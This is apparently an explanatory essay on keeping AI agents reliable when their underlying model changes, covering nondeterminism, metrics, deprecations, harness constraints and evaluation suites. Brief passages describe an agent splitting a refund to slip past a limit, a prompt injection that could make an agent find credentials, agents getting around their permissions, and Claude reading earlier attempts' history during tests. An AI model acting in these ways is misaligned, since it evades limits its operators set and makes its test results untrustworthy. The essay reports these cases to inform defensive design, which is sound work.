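# Keeping AI agents reliable when the underlying model changes: prompt design, testing and the upkeep of tests

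## What makes an agent reliable, and what changes when its model changes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, directed by a prompt and a surrounding program. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search through documents. Most of these companies rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which releases new versions through the year and often withdraws an old one little more than a year after its release. An agent that worked well in spring may run on a different model by winter, with the same prompt and tools. People who build agents disagree about what keeps behaviour steady through such a change, and part of the disagreement is about what "reliable" means.

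### The parts of an agent, and one run

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model (including its version and sampling settings) and orchestration logic. Orchestration logic is more commonly called the harness, the program that assembles the model's input, carries out tool calls, retries after errors and determines when to stop. Strictly speaking, the tools belong to the harness, but it helps to list them separately because teams change them separately. A test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions.

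*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a customer-service agent that handles refunds as its running example. Suppose the agent's prompt contains a shop's refund policy: the agent may refund up to 100 dollars by itself and must pass anything larger to a person. Its tools look up an order, verify a customer's identity, issue a refund, send a confirmation and escalate a case. A customer writes that order A173 arrived broken. The harness combines the prompt, the message and the list of tools into one input, and the model produces text that the harness parses as a call to `lookup_order` with the number A173. The order database returns a price of 60 dollars and a delivery date. The harness appends this result to the input and runs the model again. The run ends after the agent verifies the customer's identity, issues the refund and sends a confirmation.

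The trace is the ordered record of every model output, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the shop's systems afterwards. Anthropic separates the two because an agent can end by telling a customer that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. Similarly, a final message confirming a refund doesn't prove that the payments table records one.

### Why the same agent acts differently from run to run

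Send the same message again and the agent's first move may be different. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the top score. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a refund agent with four possible first moves, treating each move as a single token for simplicity. With scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then picks a move at random using these probabilities, so more than a third of runs would begin with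 something other than looking up the order. At a temperature of 0.5 that share falls to 13%, and at 2 it rises to 55%.

When a model is run again on the same input, a different output often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change the tool call, and with it the result and the input to every later step. If the agent escalates the case about A173, a 60-dollar refund that should have taken seconds waits in a queue for a person.

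Random draws of this kind are repeatable in principle, because they come from a pseudo-random generator controlled by a seed. A simpler option is to avoid them by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the top-scoring token every time. Many current models no longer support this setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related sampling settings as removed from the version of its programming interface dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include them fail. Google ignores the same settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, and advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

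Even where the setting is still available, it does not guarantee identical output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A busy server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, a difference in the last digit can reverse them, and the text diverges from there. This explanation comes from Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. An agent can therefore handle the same complaint differently depending on how busy the server is.

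*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one fixed prompt on the open model Qwen3-8B, both alone and in four kinds of batch, always choosing the most likely token. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo output at token 58. In the other three batches, it matched exactly. This shows that batching can change the output, but one prompt can't show how often. Near-ties, where a small numerical difference can change which token is chosen, may be common, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the gap between the top two tokens is often minimal in reasoning models. It also found that higher-precision arithmetic brought the variation close to zero across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. A company that runs its own model can use that remedy, but one that rents a model can't control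 the server's arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that wrongly assume repeatable output.

The agent's environment can also change between runs. For example, the order database may have changed, or the payment service may have timed out. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying these inputs in any test of repeatability, so that both runs happen under the same conditions.

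### Why an average is not enough

If behaviour varies, a single pass or fail says little about a task, and what matters is the probability $p_t$ that the agent succeeds at task $t$ on any one attempt. Two measures build on it. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Averaged over $N$ tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k}$$

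Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a coding assistant that proposes several fixes, and pass^k for customer-facing agents.

Two refund agents can both average 75% on a test set in different ways. Agent A always passes the same 75% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 75% chance of passing each task.

| Attempts (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
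|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A common shortcut for pass^k is to raise the overall average to the power $k$. This works for agent B, but for agent A it gives 0.32 instead of the correct 0.75. The shortcut never overstates pass^k, but it is exact only when every task is equally hard for the agent, so pass^k has to be calculated task by task.

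The two agents need different repairs. If agent A fails only on orders paid partly with a gift card, for example, the shop can send those orders to a person and trust the agent with the rest. The shop can't pick out in advance the orders that agent B will get wrong. Agent B would do well where someone can spot a failure and try again, but a refund to the wrong account is hard to reverse.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency alone as the average over tasks of $(2p_t-1)^2$. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.25. An agent that fails every task every time also gets 1, so the score is only useful next to a success rate. The paper treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are robustness (whether the refund agent can handle a reworded request or a tool that times out), predictability (whether its stated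 confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how often it breaks its constraints and how bad the results are).

### What can change under a deployed agent

The most visible change is an upgrade the company chooses. Providers describe new models in general terms, and *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that release notes do not cover one application's formatting rules or business logic. Google's migration guide for Gemini 3.6 Flash says the model finishes multi-step work with fewer tool calls than its predecessor. The identity check is a tool call, so the new model might skip it. An upgrade can also force changes to the harness. The same guide tells developers to stop writing the opening words of the model's reply, which some harnesses did to force a particular output format. A team that follows these instructions changes its model and its harness on the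 same day, and if refunds go wrong afterwards, it will not know which change caused the problem.

Sometimes the company has to change models because the provider withdraws the one it uses. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models. On September 30, 2026, it announced the retirement of the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model have failed since November 30. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety or legal reasons. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI's schedule also lists November 30, 2026 as the end date for its Agent Builder, stored prompts and dashboard for running evaluations.

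A company's model can also change without the company choosing to change it, if its harness requests the model by an alias, a name that moves to newer releases. Google switches the version behind its "latest" names at every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and the new version may be an experimental one. According to the copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026), `gemini-flash-latest` began to point to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026. An alias can also look just like the name of a fixed release. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated release of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is one fixed release.

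Even when the model version is fixed, the service around the model can change. Anthropic keeps the weights of a named model constant but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Users can't easily tell such an unannounced change from ordinary variation. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and they suspect a change in the infrastructure. They may be right, but ordinary variation would be enough to explain the failure, since they ran each prompt only three to five times and report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

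### Regressions and negative flips

A regression is a fall in the quality of behaviour after a change to the model, prompt, tools or harness. Two good replies from an agent to the same customer will rarely match word for word, so a regression test for an agent shouldn't require the new output to equal the old, as a test of ordinary software can. Bhardwaj instead counts a regression when the success rate falls by more than a margin $\delta$ chosen by the team: $p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - \delta$.

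An agent's overall pass rate can rise while it gets worse at particular tasks. Chishti and colleagues use the term "negative flip", from 2024 work by Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues, for a task that the old version passed and the new version fails. Suppose the refund agent passes 80 of 100 test tasks on the old model and 85 on the new one. That could mean eleven new successes and six negative flips. If the agent should have refused a refund in all six, the shop is arguably worse off despite the higher score.

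However, counting flips from single runs can mislead. If agent B runs twice with nothing changed, on average 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, of its tasks will pass the first time and fail the second, while agent A would show no such flips. Distinguishing flips caused by a model change from this random variation takes repeated runs and a statistical test.

### Two questions inside one dispute

People who argue about what makes agents reliable are often answering different questions. Some are explaining what makes an agent behave the same way tomorrow, while others are explaining what evidence would justify believing that it will.

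The shop's 100-dollar limit shows the difference. Stating the limit in the prompt makes the agent more likely to respect it. A check in the harness that rejects any larger call to `process_refund` is more effective, though an agent can still get past it by issuing two 90-dollar refunds on one order unless the check adds them up. A test with forty customers who plead for 150 dollars doesn't change the agent's behavior, but without testing, the team doesn't know how often the agent obeys the prompt, and anything it learns from using one model may not hold for the next.

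The two questions overlap. A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for which test results allow a change to go live. It keeps bad versions away from customers, so measurement affects what they experience. A check in the harness also supplies some evidence by itself, since an engineer can read the code. Still, separating the questions resolves some apparent disagreements. In its migration guide, Google recommends explicit instructions for determinism, and in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* it recommends tracking pass rates so that teams can "tweak prompts and upgrade models safely". The pass rates are meant to show whether the instructions produced the intended behaviour.

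There are four main views on what makes an agent reliable. The design view is that reliability comes from precise prompts, well-made tools and code that leaves the model few ways to go wrong. The testing view is that a team can rely on an agent only if the team tests it on an up-to-date set of tasks before every change and acts on the results. Others expect most inconsistency to fade as models get better at following instructions and recovering from mistakes. A fourth group favors live feedback, because real customers expose failures no test author would think of. They believe a team should release gradually, watch the traces and fix what breaks.

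## The view that reliability is designed in through prompts and program structure

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer 150 dollars when its limit is 100. People who hold the design view look for the cause in what the shop built. Perhaps the prompt stated the limit vaguely, or the order record never reached the model, or the payment tool accepted any amount. An engineer can fix each of these without waiting for a better model. Osmani claims in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model in a great harness beats "a great model with a bad harness", though the evidence is personal experience.

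This view appeals to companies that rent their model, because they control the prompt, the tools and the harness but can't alter the model's weights or postpone its retirement. For example, a check that rejects refunds over 100 dollars works the same way whichever model is in use.

### Instructions, examples and context

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* defines its subject as writing instructions so that a model consistently produces content that meets the developer's requirements. An ambiguous instruction makes the output less consistent because it spreads probability over several readings, so repeated runs will follow different ones. For example, "Be generous when goods arrive damaged" doesn't settle whether a scratched box counts as damage, or whether the 100-dollar limit includes postage. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about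 the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will also confuse the model. It also recommends giving the reason for a rule. A model told that software will read its reply aloud can infer more than it could from the rule "never use ellipses".

Anthropic counts worked examples among the most reliable ways to constrain the format, tone and structure of a model's output. The examples should vary, because a model can pick up a pattern the developer didn't intend. If every sample refund in the prompt is for broken china, the agent may hesitate to refund a missing parcel. However, OpenAI's *Function calling* warns that examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that examples of tool use narrow what its newest models will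 try, and recommends designing more expressive tools instead.

The context is everything the model receives with a request, including the system prompt, the conversation, retrieved documents and earlier tool results. An agent whose context lacks the delivery date has to look it up or guess. Too much context also causes problems. Anthropic read transcripts of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". It cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced a detailed rule against long comments with an instruction to write code that reads like the code around it.

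OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports something similar. In a sample of internal coding-agent runs, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample and describes the ranges as directional. Still, the two reports suggest that clear instructions can be short.

The refund agent needs a prompt that states the shop's rules. A coding agent can infer a project's conventions from its files, but no agent can infer that a shop chose 100 dollars as its limit. OpenAI still advises developers to state domain context, hard constraints and the actions that need approval.

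### Constraints in the program

A prompt changes how likely an action is, but no wording reduces the chance to zero. The text Anthropic recommends for agents that handle payments instructs the model never to send a payment, but Anthropic warns developers that this text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". For an agent that must never pay, Anthropic recommends removing every tool that can transfer funds and supplying one that only adds payment requests to a queue for a person to approve or reject. The worst the agent can then do with money is add a bad request to the queue.

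An **output schema** lists the fields an answer or tool call must contain and the type of each. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that its software compiles the schema into a grammar and restricts the model to tokens the grammar allows. A refusal or a reply that hits its length limit may still not fit the schema, and a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation and no error. A valid call can also name the wrong order. Anthropic's schemas don't support numerical maximums, so a schema can require the refund amount to be a number but can't cap it at 100. The shop has to enforce that limit in the code that receives the call.

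**Narrow tools** limit which actions the model can request. In OpenAI's refund example, if the program already knows which order the customer means, the function should be `submit_refund()` with no order number for the model to fill in, and code should supply the number. The model then can't use that function to refund a different order. Code could set the amount from the order record in the same way. OpenAI also recommends combining functions that always run in sequence. If the refund function includes the identity check, a new model that makes fewer tool calls can't skip the check. Narrow tools are less flexible, however, and may not suit a customer with a complaint about two orders.

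**Fixed workflows** use code to set the sequence of steps. For a refund request, the code might look up the order, check the customer's identity, ask the model whether the complaint qualifies, and then issue or refuse the refund. The model makes only one judgement and can't rearrange the other steps, though it can still misjudge evidence such as a photograph of a broken vase. Anthropic says its current models handle most multi-step reasoning without splitting the task into separate requests, but that splitting is still useful for inspecting intermediate results or enforcing a particular sequence.

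**Step limits** cap the number of steps a run can take before it stops or a person looks at it. If each step goes right 98% of the time and nothing corrects an error, a ten-step run succeeds about 82% of the time and a fifty-step run about 36%. A limit doesn't make any single step more accurate. With a ten-step limit, a case that needs twelve steps will stop unfinished, so the harness needs somewhere to send it. OpenAI suggests prompt wording that caps the number of retries, but the model may not follow it, whereas a counter in the harness will stop the run.

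With **human approval**, the harness holds a tool call until a person accepts it. The prompt has to be consistent with this. Anthropic points out that if the only payment tool waits for approval, and the prompt forbids the model to initiate payments, the model won't call the tool and the person will never see a request. A prompt can also cause too many requests. OpenAI found that repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions, and a reviewer who gets a hundred trivial requests a day will probably read them less carefully. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to specify which decisions need the user's input, and its sample prompt has the agent stop before anything irreversible or destructive.

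Some of these constraints outlast a model change better than others. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same container (an isolated computing environment) as the credentials for other systems. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read could get those credentials by persuading the agent to look around its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials out of reach of the model's code. It could have limited what each credential allowed instead, but that would have assumed there were things the model couldn't do with limited access, which may stop being true as models improve.

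Other parts of a harness compensate for a model's weakness and can become useless when the weakness goes away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the resets became "dead weight".

### What teams with deployed agents report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on how companies apply these ideas. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had an agent in full production and six were running pilots. The main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so each percentage is based on fewer than 86 answers.

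| Practice | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model used without weight tuning | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| No benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Structured workflow set in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Prompt written by hand, with or without help from a language model | 79% | 53 survey answers |
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
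| Human evaluation of outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |

Weight tuning means training a model further for a particular job. A benchmark set here is a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. The teams without one relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Pan and colleagues word the step threshold both as "at most 10" and as "fewer than 10", so it is unclear whether exactly 10 steps is included. The figure for human evaluation represents 23 of the 31 people who answered. If those 31 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between about 57% and 86%, but they weren't, because the survey went out through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks.

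An AI insurance agent described in the interviews must follow a fixed sequence of coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification, but has some freedom within each stage. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three kept them in sandboxes or simulated environments away from live systems. Only one agent explored without a set plan, and it migrated software in a sandbox where automated checks could verify the result.

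Constraints in code can fail too. One team gave its agent the same access rights as its user, but reported that agents could still get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Of the 33 systems with an answer on prompt length, 52% used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens and 12% used prompts of more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that the long prompts grew as teams added guardrails and exceptions, a build-up sometimes called prompt debt.

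Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through advances in models or algorithms. They explain this partly by the effect of model changes on fine-tuning. Interviewed teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and breaks when the underlying model changes, so the company has to pay for the training again. Prompts have an advantage here because a developer can try them on the new model the same afternoon.

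However, teams also reported that prompts, harnesses and evaluations become tied to one model's behaviour. Newer models can break a working agent, and the team behind a software development assistant had to keep older models running beside the new ones, which works only until the provider withdraws them. So the interviews support only the claim that prompts are easier to repair than fine-tuned weights. They don't show how often prompts still work after an upgrade, which would require testing the same prompts across models.

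### From common practice to cause

The agents in the table reached users, and most of them are simple and tightly controlled. Simplicity and control may have made them reliable, but the study can't establish that.

Suppose 100 companies try to build an agent. Eighty use fixed workflows, twenty let the model plan for itself, and one in five in each group deploys its agent. A researcher who interviews the twenty companies that deployed will find that sixteen used fixed workflows, the same proportion as in the table, even though workflows had no effect on the chance of deployment. To learn whether workflows help, the researcher would also need to know how the failed projects were designed.

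Pan and colleagues compare deployed agents with the full set of survey responses, which also includes prototypes, research projects and retired systems. Agents in the full set run for more steps before a person intervenes. The researchers interpret this as a sign that teams deliberately limit autonomy to make production systems reliable. That is plausible, and some interviewees said so. But the two groups overlap, and a prototype isn't a failed product. Companies may also choose easier, lower-risk tasks for deployment, and easier tasks need fewer steps.

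A more basic problem is that the study didn't measure reliability. Pan and colleagues define it as the probability of failure-free operation over a specified period in a specified environment, but they don't report that probability for any system. Their finding that reliability is the top development challenge also has limited support. Of 29 respondents, 11 (38%) ranked "Core Technical Performance" first, and that category also includes scalability, response time and computing resources.

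Human review makes it harder still to tell how reliable the agents were. Suppose a shop's agent gets 20 of every 100 refund decisions wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so 2 reach customers. After a model upgrade, the agent gets 30 wrong and 3 reach customers. The agent has become much worse, but customers barely see the change. The reviewer now makes 27 corrections per 100 decisions instead of 18, and the shop will miss the decline unless someone counts the corrections.

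A defender of the design view can fairly reply that the reviewer is part of the design. Customers care whether they get the right refund, not whether a model or a person decided it, and Pan and colleagues think human oversight may last as a deliberate design principle. I find this persuasive as a defence of the practice, but it changes the claim from reliability through prompts and program structure to reliability that also depends on human review.

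It supports relying on an agent together with its reviewer, but gives little evidence of what would happen if the shop removed the reviewer to save money.

The data are also old for this field. The interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and step limits that suited those models may be too tight now. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

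Better evidence would come from holding the model constant, changing one part of the design and measuring the result. The prompt cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to this, and both companies needed evaluations to know that the shorter prompt was safe. OpenAI tells developers to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same evaluations. Anthropic tells them to assume that a technique that names a particular model was measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another.

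Constraints in code need less of this. An engineer can read `submit_refund()` and see that the model can't enter a different order number. But the engineer can't tell from the code how often the agent will call it for a customer who isn't owed a refund.

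## The view that reliability comes from systematic testing

The shop needs test runs to find out how often the agent pays a customer who isn't owed a refund. People who hold the testing view also treat the evaluation suite (a set of tasks, the environment they run in and the graders that score the results) as the lasting description of what the agent should do, and the prompt as only the current way of getting one model to do it. When the provider withdraws that model, the shop can replace the prompt, so long as the new agent passes the same tasks.

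### Prompt debt

Breunig (2026), in *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, describes what happens as guardrails and exceptions build up in long prompts. In his invented example, which the publisher Tim O'Reilly reported from a talk, a prompt sorts support tickets into billing, technical, account, refunds or other. Anyone could write the first version in ten seconds. A few weeks later, it contains "REFUND REQUESTS ARE NOT BILLING", the same rule in different words, and a plea not to make this common mistake.

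As fixes pile up, new ones start to break old ones, because any sentence in a prompt can change how the model interprets the others. Developers become afraid to change the prompt, and colleagues can't help much because only the author knows why each threat in it is there. Eventually the prompt works with only one model, because its capitals and repetitions were added to overcome that model's trained tendencies, and the next model has different ones.

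There is some direct evidence that one fix can break another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested five versions of a prompt on two open models, with 30 test cases for each of three jobs. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data. But adding a set of generic rules to the end of the user's message cut one model's passes on questions answered from supplied documents from 26 of 30 to 9. The models were small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Commey produced the 30 cases by expanding a smaller hand-written set, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in the models companies rent today.

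Breunig cites a report by the monitoring company Datadog, in which GPT-4o was still the most used model in March 2026, as evidence that prompts lock a company in. Companies could be keeping GPT-4o because they fear rebuilding their prompts, but they could also be keeping it because their product works well enough and nobody has looked at it since launch.

Breunig's remedy is to define behaviour with "measurements, not prose" and then let software search for the prompt. He recommends DSPy, an open-source framework that does this. He has a stake in it because he is one of its maintainers and, according to his speaker page, QCon SF's *Drew Breunig*, chief executive of CMPND, a company that helps teams build applications with it.

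*Prompts are technical debt too* makes the same diagnosis but draws a different lesson. Old code tends to fail with an error, whereas prompts "decay silently", so a developer may just conclude that the new model is disappointing. The essay recommends writing as little prompt text as possible and using a coding tool whose maker retunes it for every model. That may suit a programmer, but a shop with a prompt written around its own refund policy has no outside company to retune it.

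### The suite as specification

Breunig describes each patch as an evaluation that somebody wrote inside the prompt instead of outside it. The line about refunds and billing exists because a refund ticket once went to the wrong queue. If the team saves that ticket with its correct label, it can use the ticket to test any prompt on any model. Saving only the line in capitals leaves the team with a workaround that may do nothing for the next model and no record of the case that led to it.

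Anthropic adds that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently. Agreeing on the correct result for a task with a 96-dollar vase and 8 dollars of postage settles whether postage counts towards the shop's limit.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that a prompt can't serve as the full specification, in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three applications. For example, a trip adviser should mention visas. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and checked the outputs against all of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated only that one. With 19 in the prompt, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

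Leaving requirements out of the prompt is also risky. The models often met unstated requirements anyway, but after a model update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of them, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Developers have reason to leave some requirements out, but they can't safely stop checking them. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of all requirements outside the prompt and testing every new model against it. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models can probably follow longer lists, which would weaken the case for leaving requirements out.

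Calling the test suite a specification is an overstatement in one respect, because a suite defines correct behaviour only for the cases it contains. The rule "a person must approve refunds over 100 dollars" applies to every amount above 100 dollars, but a finite set of tasks can test only some of those amounts. It is safer to call the written list of requirements the specification and to treat the tasks as the team's way of finding out whether the agent meets it.

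Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, argue that testing would still be needed if models became much better. *Will today's evaluation methods still be relevant in 5-10 years* (2025), an entry in the AI Evals FAQ that grew out of their course, concedes that today's prompting tricks may become obsolete. But they say somebody would have to verify that even a perfect model was solving the right problem, and that people often discover what they want only by watching what a model does.

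Anthropic recommends building evaluations for a planned capability before the agent can deliver it. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no". They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to guess them in advance, so a team should write evaluators for errors it has seen. They allow an exception for known constraints, which makes the disagreement much smaller. The shop can write a test for its 100-dollar limit before the first customer arrives, but it has to read the traces to find out that the agent escalates any complaint containing the word "lawyer".

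Husain and Shankar also earn money from this work. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), they mention helping more than 50 companies. The course is paid, and their book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026), came out in October. This matters most for Husain's figure, quoted in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, that their projects spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. Companies that hire evaluation specialists are likely to spend a lot of time on evaluation, so the figure is a poor guide to what other teams need.

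### The pipeline for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has been live for a month. Someone who knows the shop's policy first reads a hundred of the agent's traces, notes what went wrong in each failed run, and sorts the notes into groups. Perhaps the agent paid nine customers without an identity check, escalated seven cases it could have settled, and refunded the wrong amount six times.

Notes on failures should describe what went wrong and leave the cause for later. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) presents a pipeline in which a language model labels each failure by its symptom, such as a missing step, without seeing the agent's prompt or code. When the model could see both, later versions of the agent broke 6.7% of the tasks that had worked before, up from 3.1%.

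Next, the team turns the groups into requirements specific enough to check. In Commey's example, the requirement that a chatbot be "accurate" might become three properties: retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the bot declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. For the shop, "be careful with money" becomes "verify identity before any refund" and "refunds on one order never total more than 100 dollars without a person's approval".

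A task then needs a starting state and an acceptable end state:

| Customer's request | Starting state | Acceptable end state |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a broken vase | Order A173, 60 dollars, delivered, no earlier refund | One refund of 60 dollars, no open case |
| Refund for a broken lamp | Order of 150 dollars, delivered | No refund, one case in the human queue |
| The lamp again, but as two payments of 75 dollars | As above | No refund, one case in the human queue |
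| Angry demand for a refund and a manager | Order of 95 dollars, arrived broken | One refund of 95 dollars, no open case |

The last row is there for balance. If every task about a difficult customer ended in escalation, an agent that escalated everyone would score well. Anthropic had this problem with web search, so its team wrote some questions that required a search and others that the model should answer without one.

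Anthropic also suggests checking that each task is sound. Two experts in the subject should independently reach the same verdict on a run, and each task should come with a reference solution that passes every grader. If a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard. Twenty to fifty tasks taken from real failures are enough to start with, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

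The team runs every task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop's systems. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. A refund left in the database by the previous run could also distort the results. The team needs more runs to detect smaller regressions.

Grading combines several checks, and Anthropic's example of a refund task uses four. A query confirms that the database contains a processed refund and a resolved ticket. A second check looks for the identity verification, a refund call of at most 100 dollars and the confirmation message. A third limits the conversation to ten turns. Fourth, an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. The judge also makes errors. The check on the refund amount,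 like the limit in the harness, has to add up all the refunds on one order.

In the same guide, Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took, since agents often find valid routes that the test's author missed. Checking for an identity verification doesn't really conflict with that advice, because the shop requires the verification for its own sake, and the payments table can look correct even if the agent skipped it. But the shop has no reason to care whether the agent looked up the order before or after greeting the customer, so a test that required one sequence would fail good runs.

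The release gate comes next, and blocks the change if the results miss any of its limits.

Whether or not a change passes the gate, the team records the model's dated name and the versions of the prompt, tool definitions, harness, tasks, graders and judge. If two records differ only in the model, the team knows to look there for the cause of a lower score. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* also recommends practising the return to an earlier version, because teams that never do so find out during an incident that the old files or permissions are missing. AWS sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations, the product its guidance names for quality gates.

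When monitoring turns up a new kind of failure, AI Evals FAQ's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* advises adding representative examples to the tests that run before release. If a customer gets a second refund by writing in from another email address, that case becomes a new test that every later version has to pass.

### Two suites with different jobs

The agent should pass some tasks in the shop's collection every time, but can't do others yet, such as untangling a complaint about three orders and a gift card. Anthropic keeps these two kinds of task in separate suites. It expects agents to pass close to 100% of a **regression suite**, so any drop in the pass rate is a warning. A **capability suite** starts with a low pass rate and gives the team something to work towards.

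Combining regression and capability tasks in one score can hide damage. Suppose the shop has 80 regression tasks that pass 99% of the time and 20 capability tasks that pass 20% of the time, for a combined score of 83.2%. On a new model, the regression tasks fall to 94% and the capability tasks rise to 45%. The combined score rises to 84.2%, although the agent now fails six times as often at work it used to do reliably.

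Once the agent reliably handles a capability task, such as the gift-card complaint, that task "graduates" into the regression suite. A capability suite can no longer measure improvement once the agent passes every task in it, so the team has to write harder ones.

Anthropic says that when a stronger model comes out, teams with evaluations can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic offers no measurements to support it, and it sells the models that customers would upgrade to.

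### Grouping tests by risk

Even within a regression suite, failures aren't equally serious. A refund to the wrong account costs more than a clumsy apology, and an average treats them alike. Chishti and colleagues propose that a company write a **production contract** for its application, meaning a set of required behaviours with a measurable threshold for each. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and applies a separate gate to each group. Their example is an assistant that writes backend code:

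- code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, including certain mandatory ones
- structured output must follow the required format 100% of the time
- security checks must find no violations

An update that writes better database code but breaks the format twice would fail the second gate, whatever its overall score. Failing it triggers a review, after which the team might adapt the prompt or return to the old model.

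To test the scheme, they wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output. They entered each one by hand three to five times in the web interface of seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran the generated code against tests where they could and inspected the rest themselves. Authentication and SQL functions stayed stable across models, while the output for JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the others wrote Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata.

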